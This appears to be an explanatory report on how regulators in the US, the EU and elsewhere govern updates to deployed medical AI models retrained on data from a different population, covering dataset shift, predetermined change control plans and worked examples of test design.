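# Governing updates to deployed AI when the training data come from a different population

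## How a deployed model is updated, and why the source of the data matters

Medical AI systems are mostly machine-learning models, programs that find statistical patterns in the records or images of past patients and use those patterns to assess new patients. One model may mark chest X-rays that suggest pneumonia, while another estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and many other places treat such software as a medical device, so its maker needs authorisation or certification before selling it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how these systems lose accuracy after release, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025.

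After a regulator authorises a device, hospitals change and makers collect new data that could improve it. An update is any change to a deployed model after its first authorisation. The updates that matter here come from retraining the model on new data from a particular group of people, the source population. The people on whom doctors use the updated model are the target population. A maker might retrain on scans from a few large teaching hospitals and then send the new version to rural clinics that contributed no scans. Regulators have to decide what the maker must show before it sends the new version to those clinics.

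### From new data to a new version

Suppose a company sells a model that reads chest X-rays. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA researchers (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), lists several reasons the company might retrain it: a known change in the input, an observed drop in performance, a large stock of new training data, or a move to newer technology. To retrain the model, the company gathers images and their labels, the correct answers the model learns from. It can use only the images that hospitals will share, so the source population depends largely on convenience.

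The company divides its data into three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; newer edition August 2025) defines. Training data set the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Tuning data help the company choose among a few candidate versions. The company uses test data, which it keeps out of training, to estimate how well the finished version performs. The FDA recommends that training and test data both represent the intended use population, the patients for whom it authorised the device, in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. It adds that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Otherwise a model could score well by relying on practices specific to the hospitals that supplied its training data.

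The manufacturer then compares the updated model's performance with acceptance criteria, which are thresholds it set in advance. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes this stage. It was published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get approval for listed future changes along with the original device. The manufacturer tests the intended change and anything it might have affected unintentionally. The manufacturer must not release an update that fails. If the update passes, the manufacturer deploys it, revises the labelling and tells users where necessary.

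A hospital can also run its own trial. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recommend running a model in "silent mode", in which the hospital records the outputs without acting on them and compares them with what happened to the patients. The developer can then fine-tune the model by briefly training it further on the data from that trial.

All this assumes a distinct new version that someone can test. A locked model meets that assumption because it stays fixed until the maker releases a new version. Gerke and colleagues (2020) noted in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that every AI device the FDA had reviewed by then was locked. They also thought that much of the value of medical AI lay in its ability to change as more representative data arrived. Continual learning retrains a model repeatedly or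 automatically as data come in. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* (2022) describes its purest form, in which the model changes in real time without controlled version releases. The model in use may then differ from the one a tester examined last week. A middle course, which Burgon and colleagues call adaptive AI, is to retrain in separate steps and number each version. The FDA reserves "continuous learning" for updates that software applies automatically, without a person's review or action.

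A maker must also choose between a global update, which sends the same change to every site, and a local update, which changes the model for one hospital or patient group. A local update can reduce the mismatch between source and target by using data from the hospital where the model will run, whereas a global update lets data from a few hospitals change the model everywhere. But local updates create many versions, each of which needs its own tests on a smaller body of data. IMDRF warns makers to consider how global and local changes interact, and notes that some jurisdictions may not allow changes for a single institution or patient.

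### Measures of performance, and what prevalence does to them

Five measures recur in the evidence on updates:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.
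- Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk. Of the patients whom a well-calibrated model scores at 80%, about 80% turn out to have the disease.

A model that loses sensitivity misses more diagnoses. A loss of specificity causes more false alarms, which lead to needless tests, anxiety and avoidable treatment, as Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*. The paper gives the consensus view of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator.

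A model can keep both and still become much less useful. PPV depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and use it on 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
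| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |

With the same software, doctors in the first location get more than two true alarms for every false one, while doctors in the second get more than five false alarms for every true one. Anyone who authorised the model on its sensitivity and specificity alone would have no warning of this difference.

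### The three forms of dataset shift

Prevalence is only one of the ways in which populations differ. Let X stand for the information the model receives about a patient, such as age, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan, and let Y stand for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of findings and outcome occurs in a population. Dataset shift is a difference in P(X,Y) between the data from which a model learned and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

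P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Guan and colleagues distinguish three forms of shift using P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the findings, and P(X|Y), the distribution of the findings given the outcome.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. The model's estimates remain correct if it learned the right risk for every kind of patient, but it may not have if the training data included few young people. Even when the estimates are correct, they observe, the number of patients above a treatment threshold can change considerably, so more or fewer people are treated although the model is the same.

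Label shift is a change in how common the disease is, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, more patients are sick, but they look like the sick patients seen before. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady because both depend only on how the findings look in people with and without the disease. PPV changes, as in the table, and so does calibration. Guan and colleagues describe a model from a hospital with a 10% disease rate that underpredicts risk in a hospital with a 20% rate. The odds of disease before any findings rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A patient whom the model scores at 10% has a true risk of 20%, and one whom it scores at 50% has a true risk of 69%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same and does not reveal the error. Guan and colleagues also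 review a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients well while their risk estimates drifted, though in that study the link between predictors and outcomes had changed as well.

Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, P(Y|X). New guidelines may attach a different diagnosis to the same findings, for instance. This form can spoil the ranking itself, and the remedy is to recalibrate or retrain. (Strictly, label shift alters P(Y|X) too, as the arithmetic above shows. What sets it apart is that P(X|Y) holds still, which makes the correction simple.)

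### Where shifts come from in a hospital

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of dataset shift by what happens on the ward, because clinicians can notice a new scanner but cannot see a probability distribution. Its checklist has 14 entries under three headings: technology, population and setting, and behaviour.

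Technology covers equipment and record-keeping. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose call-back rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, with no change to the AI. Changes to disease codes can do similar damage. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%, according to a study of over 18 million adults in Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. At the Mayo Clinic, a vendor's stroke detector found one of ten known stroke patients. Halamka and Cerrato write in *Shift Happens* that the clinic had cut its radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard, and the vendor had not trained the system on such grainy images.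 The cause is clear enough, though ten patients are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

Changes in population and setting include new patient groups, new treatments and the move from one kind of hospital to another. According to the supplement, a model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) reports that the sensitivity of a deep-learning system for thyroid ultrasound dropped from 92% to 84% in different hospitals. The table above held sensitivity constant to simplify the arithmetic, but in practice sensitivity often changes along with prevalence.

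The least obvious source of differences in data is human behaviour. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and in one study these ink marks changed a melanoma detector's specificity by up to 40%. Payment rules can also change what gets recorded. After the US introduced new billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose abruptly, by a factor of 2.8.

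These causes do not correspond one-to-one with the three statistical forms. Covid-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also changed the link between infection and death, so it produced both label shift and concept shift. Rotalinti and colleagues regard dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes as an open problem. This makes it harder to choose a remedy, since a change in prevalence may need only recalibration, while a new definition of the disease may require retraining.

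### A changed world and a changed model

People often use "drift" to mean two different problems. One is that the world changes while the model stays fixed. The mammography case is an example, and so is the sepsis alert that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed what a fever indicated. The usual argument for updates is that models become less accurate as the world changes, though this decline can be slow. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million Maryland discharge records in which models that predicted death in hospital stayed effective for more than a year after training.

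The other problem is that the update itself can introduce patterns from another population, even if a clinic's patients haven't changed and the old model suits them well. The simplest such pattern is the disease rate. Suppose the maker retrains the model on data from referral hospitals, where 20% of patients have the disease, and releases the new version to screening clinics, where 2% do. If sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients, a screening patient whom the new version scores at 50% has a true risk of about 7.5%.

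A model can also learn a hospital's local habits. In one hip-fracture model, accuracy fell sharply once researchers compared only patients who matched on factors such as scanner model and the date of the X-ray order. In another study, the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more predictive than the result for up to 86% of tests. Such patterns are real at the source hospital but may have no predictive value elsewhere. Guan and colleagues warn that retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned about a rare condition or a patient subgroup while it adapts to new data.

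A before-and-after score can hide all of this. Burgon and colleagues write S(M|D) for the performance of model M on dataset D, and give a toy example in which the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. The whole gain could come from an easier test set. To check, the tester has to run both versions on the same new data and compute S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data). If the difference is zero, the model has not improved. The clinic also needs the new data to come from patients like its own, because a version that performs better than its predecessor in the source population can perform worse in the target population.

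### The regulator's question

The FDA's recommendation of representative test data only partly settles what evidence from one population is enough to release an update in another. Intended use populations are broad, and an average can hide worse performance in a subgroup. A model with 92% sensitivity in nine-tenths of the patients with the disease and 72% in the remaining tenth still has 90% sensitivity overall. The danger can arise even when a maker isn't seeking new kinds of patient. IMDRF accepts that a PCCP may cover updates that use newer data to expand the subset of an existing patient population, provided they stay within the original intended use. Source and target populations can differ considerably within that limit.

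Youssef and colleagues take the stricter view that a test on outside data supports claims only about that population, in that facility, at that time. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and routines. They want every site to test a model before using it and at intervals afterward. Their reasoning is sound, but a local test can include very few patients with the disease. At 2% prevalence, a clinic that checks 1,000 patients will find about 20 with the disease. If the model catches 18 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 68% to 99%. That interval is too wide for the clinic to tell a good update from a dangerous one.

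## What US rules require before an update is released

A clinic that sees 20 cases of a disease can't monitor updates by itself, so much depends on the check before release. In the United States, the maker first applies a legal test to the planned change to decide whether it has to apply to the FDA again.

Whether an update needs a new filing depends on how the device reached the market. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Devices of the highest risk need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file again before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or any major change to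 its intended use. The threshold is lower after a PMA, when any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplemental application, with some exceptions.

Retraining alters the weights on which every output depends, so an update meant to raise accuracy would usually meet either test, even if the maker is sure it is an improvement. If a change falls below the threshold, the maker records it in its own files, and the holder of a PMA also reports it to the FDA periodically. Neither test mentions training data, so a switch from American to foreign patients' data matters legally only if it could affect safety, effectiveness or intended use.

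### The exception in section 515C

Under these tests alone, a maker that retrained its model four times a year might have to file a new application each time. Congress created an exception in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law now requires no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has already approved or cleared. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar, and a maker can always file a new application instead.

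Section 515C sets few conditions. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get authorisation for a weak model by promising to retrain it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan for these changes to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The section applies to every kind of medical device and contains nothing about AI, training data or patient populations.

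A competitor that wants to use a device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the device's predetermined change control plan. This prevents new products from gaining clearance by resembling a retrained model that no FDA reviewer has examined. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

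All the specific provisions on populations come from the FDA's PCCP guidance for AI devices. The agency issued a final edition on December 4, 2024, and replaced it on August 18, 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the August edition for device companies. Their summary matches the December text on the points that matter when training data come from a different population: representative data, test data from several sites, measures against bias, local changes and criteria for withdrawing an update.

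The FDA's December edition repeatedly names race and ethnicity among the characteristics that the data should reflect, and refers makers to a longer list in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Brown and Szewczyk mention bias and subpopulations but give no such list, and a new administration took office between the two editions. A maker writing a plan now should take the list of characteristics from the August edition and not assume that it matches the December one.

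Neither edition of the FDA guidance creates legal duties by itself, because "should" in FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something. But a maker has to follow its authorised plan. If the plan promises to test each update on patients from eight American hospitals, the maker has to do so, even though the FDA only recommended multisite testing. A plan that promises only "representative data" binds the maker to something much vaguer. Patients' protection therefore depends on what FDA reviewers persuade the maker to write in the plan before it is authorised.

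In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, and finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### What a maker may plan to change

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In the description, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which it can test. The FDA wants to know how often updates will come, whether a person or the software will carry them out, and whether they will be global or local. For a local update, the maker should also explain which conditions at a site justify treating it differently. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests that makers limit how far the software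 may change itself.

Planned changes may include retraining to improve accuracy, compatibility with other makes of scanner, or use in a specific subpopulation within the group for which the FDA already authorised the device. The last change would suit a manufacturer that initially had data from too few patients with a rare condition and has since collected more.

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. The FDA also recommends that planned changes generally stay within the indications for use, meaning the disease and patients the device is for. It accepts some exceptions, such as use with an additional device, but considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance.

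US rules come closest to restricting source populations in the FDA's account of accuracy improvements, which says these may come from retraining on "new data within the intended use population", with the same type and range of input signal. The intended use population therefore applies to the patients who supply the data as well as to those on whom doctors use the device. How much this excludes depends on the device's indications. An indication such as "adults with suspected pneumonia" covers people in every country.

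### The protocol for testing and release

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. Its four components are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA wants the maker to show which methods apply to each listed change.

Most of the FDA's recommendations about population fall under data management. The maker should explain how its rules for including patients relate to the intended use population. It should give the planned mix of patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race, weight and disease, and the planned mix of scanners and imaging protocols. The FDA also asks for the number and geographical distribution of the sites that supply data, and whether the data include enough people from identifiable subgroups, including people who belong to several at once. The maker should also explain how newer data will supplement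 or replace older data as patients and standards of care change.

In one question, the FDA comes close to asking the maker to measure the mismatch between the source and target populations. The maker should report summary statistics for each dataset and say how similar they are to those of the intended use population. A reviewer could then see, for example, that patients average 48 years old in the training data and 67 in American practice. But the FDA sets no limit on the difference, so the reviewer has to judge whether 19 years is too much.

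A maker can test at sites that supplied no training data and still miss the kinds of sites where the AI will be used. For example, it could train on data from ten teaching hospitals and test on data from five others, leaving rural clinics untested. Only the recommendation that test data represent the intended patients and environments addresses this problem.

The FDA also asks about the reference standard, the method used to establish each patient's true condition. A maker should justify its choice of standard and disclose any difference from the one it used for the original authorisation. This matters when data come from several places. If one hospital confirms pneumonia with laboratory tests and another relies on a radiologist's opinion, the label "pneumonia" means something slightly different at each. A model retrained on the second hospital's data can learn the radiologist's errors.

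**Retraining** practices cover which parts of the model may change, how the maker will avoid fitting the training data too closely, and what triggers retraining. The only question that concerns population is whether retraining could introduce bias and how the maker would reduce it. The maker chooses the trigger, which may be just a scheduled date. Retraining could therefore start because one hospital network supplied a lot of data, even if no clinic needed it.

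**Performance evaluation** covers the study design, measures, sample size and acceptance criteria. The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. The first comparison guards against small losses that add up over many updates, while the second keeps a maker from releasing a version that beats the original but is worse than the one doctors use today. The maker should also check that the update has not damaged functions it was not meant to change.

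In one hypothetical case in the FDA's guidance, a maker wants to reduce false alarms from software that monitors intensive-care patients. False alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss from the original device's sensitivity that the test will accept as "no worse". For example, if the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, the new version passes only if the statistical uncertainty around its result excludes a sensitivity below 87%. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers in its example and notes that a finished plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible. The maker proposes the numbers, and the agency's reviewers accept or reject them.

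The FDA asks which high-risk subpopulations need evaluation, but does not set a minimum sensitivity or number of patients for each. A reviewer could therefore accept a plan with an overall threshold and a promise to report subgroup results, even though a bad result in one subgroup would not block the update.

When an update fails its acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure, but it may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. A retest is reasonable if, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the results. Repeated tests on the same patients are riskier because each gives a poor update another chance to pass by luck. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data.

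In the **update procedures**, the maker explains how it will deliver the software to users, tell them about changes in performance, and monitor the device in practice. The FDA asks whether users will learn which population the maker used for validation and whether they may decline the update. It also asks how the maker will notice a change in performance in one group of patients, and whether the maker could rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell doctors about clinically meaningful differences in the results. Those differences would be some of the most useful evidence for a clinic worried about an update from elsewhere, because they concern the clinic's own patients.

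The last safeguard is rollback, the restoration of an earlier version. The FDA also asks only whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for this, "if applicable". Rolling back a local update is fairly simple. After a global update, accuracy may fall at one clinic and rise at fifty others. The maker must then either withdraw a version that helps most patients or maintain two versions at once, and a plan based on a single average performance figure won't settle which to do.

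### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker describes the plan's benefits and risks. The maker compares the unmodified device with versions that each include only one of the changes, and discusses how the changes might interact and what their combined effect would be. The assessment should cover unintended bias as well as physical harm, and explain how the tests in the protocol would control the risks.

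A maker writes this assessment when it applies for authorisation, perhaps years before it has the new data. It can assess the risk of retraining on another population only if it already knows roughly where the data will come from. A statement such as "We will retrain on additional images" gives a reviewer very little to assess unless the maker also names the intended countries, types of hospital and scanners.

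### When a maker departs from its plan

Before each release, the maker has to check whether the plan listed the change, whether the maker followed the methods in the protocol, and whether the update met the specified performance. If so, the maker can release the update without a new submission and document the decision in its quality system, the procedures it uses to control design, production and records.

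If the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) did not list the change, the maker applies the ordinary test for whether a change needs a new submission. If the PCCP listed the change but the maker did not follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission, because a PCCP contains only changes significant enough to otherwise require one. A maker that considers its departure insignificant can discuss it with the FDA, which strongly encourages this. Skipping a planned change or filing a normal submission for it does not count as a departure.

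The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", terms that in this law cover defective controls and missing notifications as well as contamination and false labels. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker can't avoid these penalties by rewriting its plan after a failed test, because changes to an authorised plan generally need a new submission too.

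Enforcement relies heavily on the maker's own records. The maker produces and keeps the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and no agency reviewer has to see the test results before the update reaches patients. If the maker later files for another change, the FDA asks for a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. An inspector who visits the company may therefore be the first outsider to check those updates.

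The FDA's new quality-system rules for device manufacturers took effect on February 2, 2026, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). They incorporate ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for these quality systems, and the FDA began using a new inspection process the same day. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* reports that the agency reissued that guidance two days later to update its references, but the PCCP guidance still carries its August 2025 date. The new rules probably make little practical difference for updates, since the FDA described the old and new requirements as substantially similar in the December 2024 guidance.

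The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the maker's manufacturing controls break the rules. For a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

The division between law and advice looks like this:

| Matter | Legal duty | FDA recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Significant change outside a plan | File a new submission before release | Discuss doubtful cases with the agency |
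| Scope of planned changes | Stay within the intended use | Generally stay within the indications for use |
| Training and test data | Follow whatever the authorised plan specifies | Represent the intended patients and settings, and test at other sites |
| Subgroups | Meet any thresholds in the authorised plan | Identify and evaluate high-risk groups |
| Release | Follow the plan and the quality system, and give adequate directions for use | Describe the change and the data behind it |
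| Rollback | Follow any criteria in the authorised plan | Consider having criteria |

### Two of the FDA's hypothetical cases

The guidance describes six hypothetical devices, each with an example of a change that fits its plan and at least one that doesn't. Two of the devices show how the rules apply to data from a particular group of patients.

The maker of a device that recommends ventilator settings at first lacked enough data on patients with a certain condition, so it obtained authorization for a plan to retrain the model for those patients and adapt it to individual sites. The aim was to bring the variability of two settings, the volume of air per breath and per minute, within a stated range. Following the protocol, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events. It can then install the update without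 a new submission, but does so only at the sites concerned and explains in the labelling how the model takes account of local experience and prevalence.

In the FDA's example, the source and target populations are similar by design, and the tests measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. The example doesn't specify how many patients each site must contribute, and finding enough of them would be the main difficulty with an uncommon condition. In a variant of the example, the maker has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It then needs a new submission, even though the aim, patients and software are the same.

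The other device helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. Its plan allows retraining to improve the detection of abnormalities, provided that both sensitivity and specificity rise significantly. The maker retrains on new images, finds that the device performs better in some of the children, and wants to say so in the labelling. It must file again because the plan did not include this claim, even though those children were already in the authorised population and the device still examines the same part of the body.

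The FDA has good reason to make the maker file before advertising a gain in children. A company that searches many subgroups after a test will probably find one with an impressive score by chance, so a claim it planned in advance deserves more trust. The rule is awkward, though, because the maker might have been able to release the update without a new submission if the same retraining had made the model worse in children, as long as overall sensitivity and specificity rose enough to meet the plan's criteria. Only a separate criterion for children would reliably have blocked that release.

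### A model retrained mostly on data from abroad

The December 2024 guidance has no worked example involving foreign data. Suppose a company has 510(k) clearance for a model that flags pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays, and only US hospitals use it. The company then retrains the model using a large, newly acquired collection of images, four-fifths of them from hospitals abroad.

Without a PCCP, the company should expect to file a new 510(k) under the ordinary test, because retraining on such different data could significantly affect accuracy. The FDA could then examine the results before release.

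If the company has a plan, whether it needs a new submission depends on how it wrote the plan. If the plan's protocol specified training data mainly from American hospitals, the company has not followed it, much like the ventilator maker that changed its reference standard. The company would then probably need a new submission, even if the retrained model is excellent.

A plan is harder to interpret if the manufacturer promises only "new data representative of the intended use population." That population could mean all adults with suspected pneumonia, including patients abroad, or only those in the American hospitals where doctors use the device, with their mix of ages, illnesses, scanners and treatment. In the guidance's sixth case, about software that highlights possible cancers, the FDA requires a new submission for a model that uses data from patients outside the intended use population,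 but this resolves the question only if foreign patients count as outside it.

The clinical reading fits the text better, because indications normally name diseases and age groups, not countries. Under that reading the company must still show that its data are representative, and the FDA's question about geographical distribution gives a reviewer a clear reason to ask for evidence. But the reviewer has to ask before authorisation. After that, the company decides how its own vague wording applies to its data, and the FDA may learn of that interpretation only at an inspection.

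Whether the update can be released then depends on the test data. Suppose the plan requires overall sensitivity to rise by at least three percentage points, and the company tests both versions on 1,000 patients with pneumonia. Of these patients, 200 come from American hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Patients with pneumonia | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|
| 800 abroad | 672 (84%) | 736 (92%) |
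| 200 in the United States | 180 (90%) | 168 (84%) |
| All 1,000 | 852 (85.2%) | 904 (90.4%) |

The new version easily meets the criterion. But in the American group it misses 32 patients, compared with 20 for the old version, and all of the device's users are American. Because of the mix of patients in the test, the company could have released an update that harms the device's users even if it had used separate test sites, hidden the test data from its developers and compared the right two versions.

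A better plan would allow foreign training data but set a strict requirement for the test, such as that sensitivity among American patients fall by no more than five points. The new version would fail, since its observed loss is six. The company would have to justify departing somewhat from the FDA's recommendation that training data be representative too. It would have a strong case, because a test on American patients can show that a model works for them even if it was trained on different patients, and representative training data can't make up for testing on the wrong patients.

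If the two versions are equally sensitive but disagree about one patient in ten, the company would need about 315 American patients with pneumonia to have an 80% chance of passing that five-point test at the usual level of statistical confidence. That is feasible for a common disease, but collecting enough cases of a rare one, or enough for separate tests in several ethnic groups, could take years. A shortage of American cases may be why the company went abroad for data.

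American hospitals might not know where an update's data came from or how the update performed on American patients. The FDA recommends that labelling describe the training, tuning and test data behind an update, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. A company that followed this advice closely would disclose that most of its images came from abroad and report the American results separately. A company that reported only that sensitivity rose from 85.2% to 90.4% would also be telling the truth, but a hospital reading that would have no reason to decline the update.

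## How other jurisdictions treat the same update

A company that sells its model in several countries has to satisfy each country's rules whenever it changes the model. The closest thing to a common approach is N90, a document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The forum published it on August 6, 2026, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

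N90 has five principles. A plan should list specific changes and keep them within the device's original intended use. A risk assessment should shape the plan's content. The maker should gather evidence of safety and effectiveness throughout the product's life, tell users how the device performs before and after a change, and keep using new data and users' experience while the device is on the market.

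IMDRF states that N90 does not set regulatory requirements, define which changes are acceptable or replace any country's law. Some countries may not accept PCCPs, and those that do may differ on which changes need authorisation.

The five principles come from a shorter text that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued together in October 2023. MHRA published the British edition as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). The older text is firmer than N90 on populations. It suggests that makers describe the data behind a model and its modifications, with those data "demonstrated to reflect the intended population", and that plans include a way to detect and reverse a change that misses its performance criteria. N90 contains neither point. It calls for a description of the relevant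 data and for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, but a maker could provide both for a test on patients outside the intended population.

The omission is probably a side effect of N90's wider scope, which covers all medical software, including programs that don't learn from data. That scope also fits badly with American practice. When the draft appeared, McCarty (2025) pointed out in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* that the FDA has one policy for AI software and another for every other device.

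N90 lets a plan use newer data to reach more of the existing patient population, but it doesn't specify whether that population includes patients in another country. Some jurisdictions may forbid changes made for a single hospital, but IMDRF lists better service to local and underserved patients among the benefits of PCCPs.

### A model that crosses a border

Suppose an American company has FDA clearance for version 1.0 of a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, along with an authorised PCCP. Following the plan, it retrains the model twice on scans from American hospitals, and doctors there now use version 1.2. In December 2026 the company decides to sell version 1.2 in Canada, Germany and the UK.

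Many regulators practise reliance, using a foreign regulator's assessment in place of part of their own. IMDRF warns that PCCPs complicate this because countries may differ on standards, the evidence they require and how far they think results generalise. It leaves the maker responsible for dealing with those differences.

The FDA reviewed version 1.0 of the pneumonia model and a plan for changing it, but may never have seen a test result for version 1.2. A foreign regulator that relied on the clearance to accept version 1.2 would be treating a review of one model as a review of another. The US rule on predicates prevents this mistake domestically. A foreign regulator that wants to rely on the FDA's work should therefore ask for the company's own records of how versions 1.1 and 1.2 performed.

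Those records may still describe only American patients. A regulator that wants to estimate local sensitivity to within five percentage points needs about 140 local patients with pneumonia, if the true sensitivity is about 90%. If 2% of the people scanned have the disease, the company would have to collect scans from about 7,000 people to find that many patients. That is a reasonable requirement for entering a large market, but a small country that insists on it may not get the product.

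Regulators vary in how much they rely on one another. The *Document Implementation Report* of September 1, 2026 (IMDRF, 2026) lists which IMDRF documents each regulator says it has implemented. Australia, Brazil, the EU and Singapore report that they follow the forum's playbook on reliance in full. Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and the US follow it in part, and the UK and Switzerland have not implemented it. A regulator can follow the playbook without accepting any particular country's authorisation, so following it is little evidence of whether version 1.2 would be allowed on the market. The report does not yet list N90, which had been out for less than four weeks. IMDRF allows that regulators may need a year or more to implement a new document.

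### Germany: the device rules in force now

FDA clearance doesn't allow the company to sell its device in Germany. Two EU laws govern devices there, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation for laboratory tests (IVDR). Most AI devices fall into classes that a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government, must assess. The notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews its technical documentation, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

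For a newcomer, one advantage of this over reliance is that the notified body examines the version the company wants to sell. The company has to define the intended patients and supply clinical evidence for them, but the MDR has no rule about where training data should come from. A model trained entirely on American scans can qualify if the company shows that it works for the intended patients. The notified body judges how much of that evidence must come from Europeans.

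A harder case arises if the company retrains again on American scans and releases the result in the US as version 1.3 under its plan. In Germany, this is a change to a certified device. For devices in the highest risk class, the MDR requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For most others, the maker has to notify the body of plans for substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices covered. The MDR has no equivalent of the American section 515C.

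Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where national authorities agree on how to read the device rules, partly fills the gap. *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), published in June 2025, answers questions about how those rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. RAPS reports the group's position that a change does not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR if the maker set it out in advance and the first assessment covered it. That comes close to a European PCCP. But the group was explaining how two laws interact, and the relevant part of the AI Act does not apply to devices yet. A company that wants to use the idea in December 2026 needs its notified body to agree.

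### What the AI Act would add in 2028

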